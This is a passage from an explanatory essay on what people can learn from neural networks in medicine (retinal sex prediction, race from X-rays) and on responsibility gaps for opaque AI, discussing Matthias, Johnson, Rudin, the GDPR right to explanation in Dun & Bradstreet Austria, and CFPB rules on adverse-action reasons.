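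A pathologist who checks for contact with fat is therefore using a cruder form of one part of a longer principle. The simplification may be worthwhile for patients, because the check is quick and needs only the slides that hospitals already prepare. But the review found only retrospective studies of the check, in which patients' outcomes were already known.

### Sex in retinal photographs

In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported that a network could tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it could tell which was which about 97 per cent of the time. This surprised eye doctors, who knew of no visible difference. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, from 2025, cites evidence that ophthalmologists do no better than chance at this task.

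In a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet replicated the result. A year later, *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reported that a network built by clinicians who wrote no code scored 93 per cent on the same measure. It correctly identified the sex in 78.6 per cent of 252 photographs from a different source. It did much worse when disease had damaged the fovea, the small pit in the retina responsible for sharp central vision, which suggests that it relied partly on that area.

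Other researchers have tried to list differences between men's and women's retinas that people can name. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (2023) describes earlier work in which the same team combined known measurements of the retina in a simple statistical formula. On average, women's retinas were greener and bluer, the disc where the optic nerve leaves the eye was more oval, and one of the arteries ran closer to the fovea. The formula ranked pairs of young adults correctly 78 per cent of the time.

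The formula scores well above chance, so people can now state part of a principle that eye doctors didn't know existed. But it scores well below the networks' 93 to 97 per cent. Features that nobody has named may not explain the whole gap, because the studies used different photographs. Still, it would be rash to assume that the networks rely on the same few measurements as the formula. The formula needs precise measurements, so its success doesn't show that a doctor could learn to judge a patient's sex by eye.

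Here the network helped mainly by showing that there was something to find. In the knot study, too, a score of 78 per cent convinced the mathematicians that a relationship existed before they knew what it was. A prediction like this can lead people to look for a principle even if nobody reads the network's weights.

### Race in X-rays

Sometimes people know that a network has learned something but can't extract a principle from it. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks can infer a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other medical images, which radiologists can't do. Although the researchers could inspect and test the networks freely, they found no cue that an expert could learn to use.

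Later work on ultrasound videos of the heart suggests there may not be a single principle to find. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, also from 2022, networks predicted age and sex well, including at another hospital. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The researchers concluded that the networks were probably predicting other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data and using those as a shortcut. If so, a doctor who learned the shortcut at one hospital might not be able to use it at another.

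Something similar could explain the X-ray results, but a study of ultrasound can't establish that. The two kinds of image record different things, and the ultrasound networks did not reach the accuracy that made the X-ray result surprising.

### How typical the successes are

A collection of cases in which people learned from a network leaves out the failures. One good case is still enough to refute the claim that people can *never* learn a network's principles, but the collection is weak evidence against the claim that they usually can't.

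In the chess study, the grandmasters improved on eight of 13 concepts, but the researchers had already discarded more than 98 per cent of the candidates. The result therefore can't be used to estimate what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. The discarded concepts weren't necessarily too hard for people, since many may have been useless or already familiar.

Selection is harder to measure in mathematics because nobody counts the projects that failed. He and colleagues do mention earlier work, including two papers that He wrote or co-wrote, in which a network detected patterns that were difficult to turn into a precise conjecture. They also warn that blindly applying sophisticated algorithms to large databases rarely works. Davies and colleagues say that their method needs large sets of examples, patterns that appear in cases small enough to calculate, and a relationship that a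 network can learn.

Besides a good network, the successes had in common experts who already understood the inputs. The mathematicians worked with quantities they had studied for years, and the pathologists could already recognise a fat cell, so when a few inputs turned out to matter, they knew what to try next. The researchers who studied X-rays were experts too, but their networks' inputs were pixels, and they could not have learned what to look for from a short list of pixels.

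## Whether designers can be excused for not knowing the rule

Suppose a hospital used a network like the ones that infer race from X-rays to decide who gets further scans, and the network put Black patients at a disadvantage. The designers might say that they didn't know what the network had learned and couldn't have found out. Andreas Matthias thinks an excuse of this kind can be valid, and that the operator can often give it too, which leaves nobody to hold responsible.

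### From control to the gap

Matthias starts from the way people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. A manufacturer specifies how a device will behave, and an operator who uses it as specified accepts responsibility for the results. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because exploding isn't something a candle is supposed to do. In both cases, responsibility follows control. His argument about learning machines runs roughly like this:

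1. A person is justly responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives in the light of them. For a machine's makers, this means being able to predict and correct its behaviour.
3. The makers of a learning machine can't do this, and neither can its operators.
4. So nobody is justly responsible for what the machine does.

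Inaccessible rules enter the argument at step 3, which Matthias supports partly by arguing that neural networks are black boxes. His separate reason is that some machines keep learning in use. He imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, even if every setting had been easy to read, because the system had changed its own settings since it was installed.

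One of Matthias's examples is a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, stores each picture with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these records to avoid difficult ground. He thinks the programmer can deny responsibility if the vehicle drives into a hole. But the vehicle has no unreadable weights, and a person could read its records, so the programmer lacked foresight about Mars rather than access to a rule.

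Many classifiers stop learning before anyone uses them, so their designers can't use the lift manufacturer's excuse. For them, step 3 depends on inaccessible rules and the limits of testing. Matthias's closest example is a system for finding lung cancer cells in biopsy images. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias excuses the programmer for a false alarm if the system's limitations were clearly known beforehand. That excuse relies on the designers' knowledge of how the system tends to go wrong, rather than on their ignorance. It therefore requires them to inspect the system, which they can do by running it on labelled images.

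Step 2 is also very demanding. Matthias accepts that makers may be able to predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but he doesn't think this helps, because a statistic about most lifts doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't make an error. Yet people are often responsible for a risk even when they don't know whom it will harm. If a network gives false alarms to 1 per cent of healthy patients and screens a million of them, its designers can expect about 10,000 false alarms. They can't say which patients will get one, but a patient who does can still fairly ask the designers why they thought that number was acceptable.

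### The decision to release it

In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the computing ethicist Deborah Johnson replied to arguments like Matthias's. In her view, nothing about the technology makes a responsibility gap inevitable. People choose to build and release a system that nobody understands, and they can answer for both choices. Her argument requires designers to know only that they lack access to the network's principles, which they can hardly deny if ignorance is their excuse.

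Matthias partly anticipates this, conceding in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, but he calls this "a different point". That is partly right, since blame for selling a lift isn't the same as blame for a particular delay. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, explain the difference by saying that people are responsible for actions under a description. In their example, a hiring system ranks April, a Black woman, last among the applicants, perhaps because of her race and sex. Herbert, the manager, may be responsible for rejecting her application but not for discriminating against her. Similarly, the designers may be responsible for releasing a system without checking it for bias, even if not for discriminating against April.

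Blaming the designers doesn't always fill the gap in responsibility, though. Baum and colleagues point out that if nobody could have foreseen the discrimination, perhaps nobody is even indirectly responsible for it. And if only the developer is responsible, the many companies that use the system have little reason to be careful with it.

### Tested but not understood

A designer might answer Johnson that releasing the network was right because it had passed good tests. Medicine is the usual comparison. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. He argues that doctors should likewise judge a diagnostic system mainly by evidence that it is accurate and reliable for its purpose. Gathering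 this evidence takes no more work than inspecting the network, and often less, because a tester has to run the network on suitable patients but doesn't have to examine its weights.

The comparison works less well when a network relies on a pattern that would disappear if doctors acted on its predictions. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate system, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked. Doctors who used the rule to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger.

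The team decided not to use the network, because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody had noticed. Testing it on more of the hospitals' records wouldn't have exposed the problem, since the pattern held there too. A clinical trial might have exposed it, but only by harming patients. The team knew to worry only because a different program's rules were short enough to read.

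Good average accuracy is also not enough for a doctor to decide what to do when she disagrees with the network about one patient. She may know something that isn't in its data. Baum and colleagues argue that someone in this position can't combine their own information with the network's without knowing what the recommendation relied on. They conclude that whoever makes the final decision needs an explanation of the recommendation, preferably one that gives reasons. This requires survey of the one recommendation, but not of the whole network.

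### Whether a readable model was available

Matthias has another answer to Johnson, that society can't do without these machines. He thinks that simple, verifiable programs can't handle tasks such as medical diagnosis and traffic control, and that most people wouldn't accept leaving them undone. If he is right, releasing a system that nobody understands may be reasonable. So Johnson's reply is strongest when the designers could have used a system they did understand.

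The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that designers often could know the rule. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she objects to building an unreadable model and then explaining it with a simpler one. The explanation must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the original model, the original would be unnecessary.

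One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules is about as accurate. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. Outsiders can't read COMPAS because its owner keeps it secret, so the example doesn't show that a short list can replace a large neural network.

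Rudin also argues more generally that, for many data sets, a large number of different models are about equally accurate, and the larger that number, the more likely at least one of them is readable. This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, and finding one may take a lot of expert work and computation.

Later research mostly supports her about data in tables, such as loan applications. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared readable models with commonly used alternatives on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But a readable design doesn't always help people as much as its designers expect. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues tested how well people understood models built for two public policy problems, and found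 that the black-box models were no harder to understand than the supposedly interpretable ones.

Designers of language models have a better excuse, because nobody has built a readable one that performs as well as the leading ones, and weight-sparse training, which makes a model easier to read, also makes it much more expensive. A bank that scores loan applications with an unreadable network will find it harder to argue that it had no choice. Rudin's argument requires that people be able to survey the model, but it doesn't require anyone to recover a principle from a network's weights. If recovery were impossible, the argument would still hold, and it would be a stronger reason to avoid such networks where the stakes are high.

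### Four kinds of responsibility

So far, "responsible" has mostly meant "open to blame". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias considers only this sense of the word, and that AI can also create responsibility gaps in three other senses.

| Kind of responsibility | What it involves | How AI can create a gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
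| Culpability | Deserving blame for wrongdoing, given what one intended, knew or controlled | Nobody involved in a self-driving car crash could individually have predicted or prevented it |
| Moral accountability | Explaining one's reasons and actions to other people | A doctor can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Public officials explaining their actions to a public forum | A government relies on a private company's system, which is harder to scrutinise |
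| Active responsibility | Working to achieve shared goals and values | Engineers look only at the technical benefits of a system |

These gaps call for different kinds of access. A designer who knows enough to foresee the harm can deserve blame without knowing the network's principle, and tests may provide enough knowledge for that. The doctor needs an explanation of a single diagnosis that she and the patient can follow. The public may need someone independent to inspect the system, which depends on contracts and secrecy as much as on the network's weights. Engineers who ignore possible harms can start taking them seriously without any further access to the network.

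Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap predates learning machines. Large organisations already had "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each has an excuse. A crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, several software companies, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. Reading the network's weights wouldn't settle which of them should have prevented it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think opacity makes the problem worse, because any one person finds it harder to foresee and control the outcome. They worry that people who can always avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to get compensation.

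*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Matthias himself notes that when no particular person is at fault for an accident, society sometimes bears the cost collectively, through taxes or insurance. Strict liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong, can also compensate victims without anyone having access to the network's principles. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that changes to liability law may not address moral responsibility.

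### An explanation of the principles actually applied

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract that cost €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

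Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. The information it gave her was short enough to take in, but the Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that it was wrong. The information suggested that CK had very good credit, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

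The Court of Justice ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. It chose this wording partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The English version uses "logic", while the Czech version uses a word that can mean "procedure" and the Polish version uses one that can mean "principles".

The court also held that a company can't meet this duty merely by sending the customer a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A file of weights would presumably fail for the same reason. An ordinary customer must therefore be able to understand the explanation, and many engineers don't understand their own networks that well. But the explanation only has to cover how the company used that customer's data to get the result.

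In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggests that it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the outcome. A company can find this out by changing the data and running the network again. This requires inspection, but the company doesn't have to work out a general principle from the weights.

The ruling doesn't give customers an automatic right to see trade secrets. The company has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. But a country's law can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austria's did.

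Dun & Bradstreet argued that the information behind CK's score was secret, and didn't claim to be unable to explain it. The Viennese court's expert thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula behind her score, and so assumed that the company could supply one. The case therefore didn't test what happens when a company really doesn't know which principles its network applied. Such a company would probably get little sympathy, because the court's main concern was that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Customers face that problem even when the company is unable to explain the decision.

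### Reasons for refusing a loan

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) addressed ignorance directly in a 2022 circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions*. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low, or tick the closest reason on a standard form if it isn't the real one.

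The CFPB concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents them from giving accurate reasons, and that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. Matthias argues that people aren't responsible for what a machine does if they can't know what it will do. The CFPB instead reasoned from the lender's duty to explain its decisions to a ban on methods it can't explain, which is close to Johnson's view that using such a system is a choice.

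A lender has to name the factors that led to a refusal, such as the age of a car, but it doesn't have to explain how or why they counted against the applicant, so it discloses only part of a principle. It may be able to identify the factors by changing one item in an application at a time and running the network again, which takes only inspection. But the CFPB warned that methods for explaining a black box after the fact are approximations. Lenders have to be able to check them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

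Accurate reasons can still leave an applicant unsure what to do. Suppose a lender approves people by the XOR rule, and an applicant has both features. Each feature is a true reason for the refusal, because removing either one would get the applicant approved. But if the applicant removed both, the lender would still refuse. The European court's suggestion can mislead people in the same way if a company reports only the effect of changing one item at a time.

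The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it now wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so would reduce the burden on businesses, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It gave these reasons for the whole list and did not specifically object to the circular's reading of the law. It also described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

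The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the circular didn't remove it. The CFPB has since amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, by the law firm Cooley, lists three changes, none of them to this duty. One change, the removal of the "effects test", does matter for opaque models. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Regulators could look for such effects by comparing a network's decisions across groups, without knowing anything about its principles.

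The CFPB may also have restored its advice. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued a very similar circular on 5 May 2026. This is unconfirmed, because the report is a trade column rather than an official text, and Liput heads a company that sells risk management tools. Even without a new circular, lenders have to give their real reasons for refusing credit. But with the CFPB enforcing less, they may face fewer questions about whether the reasons they give are the real ones.
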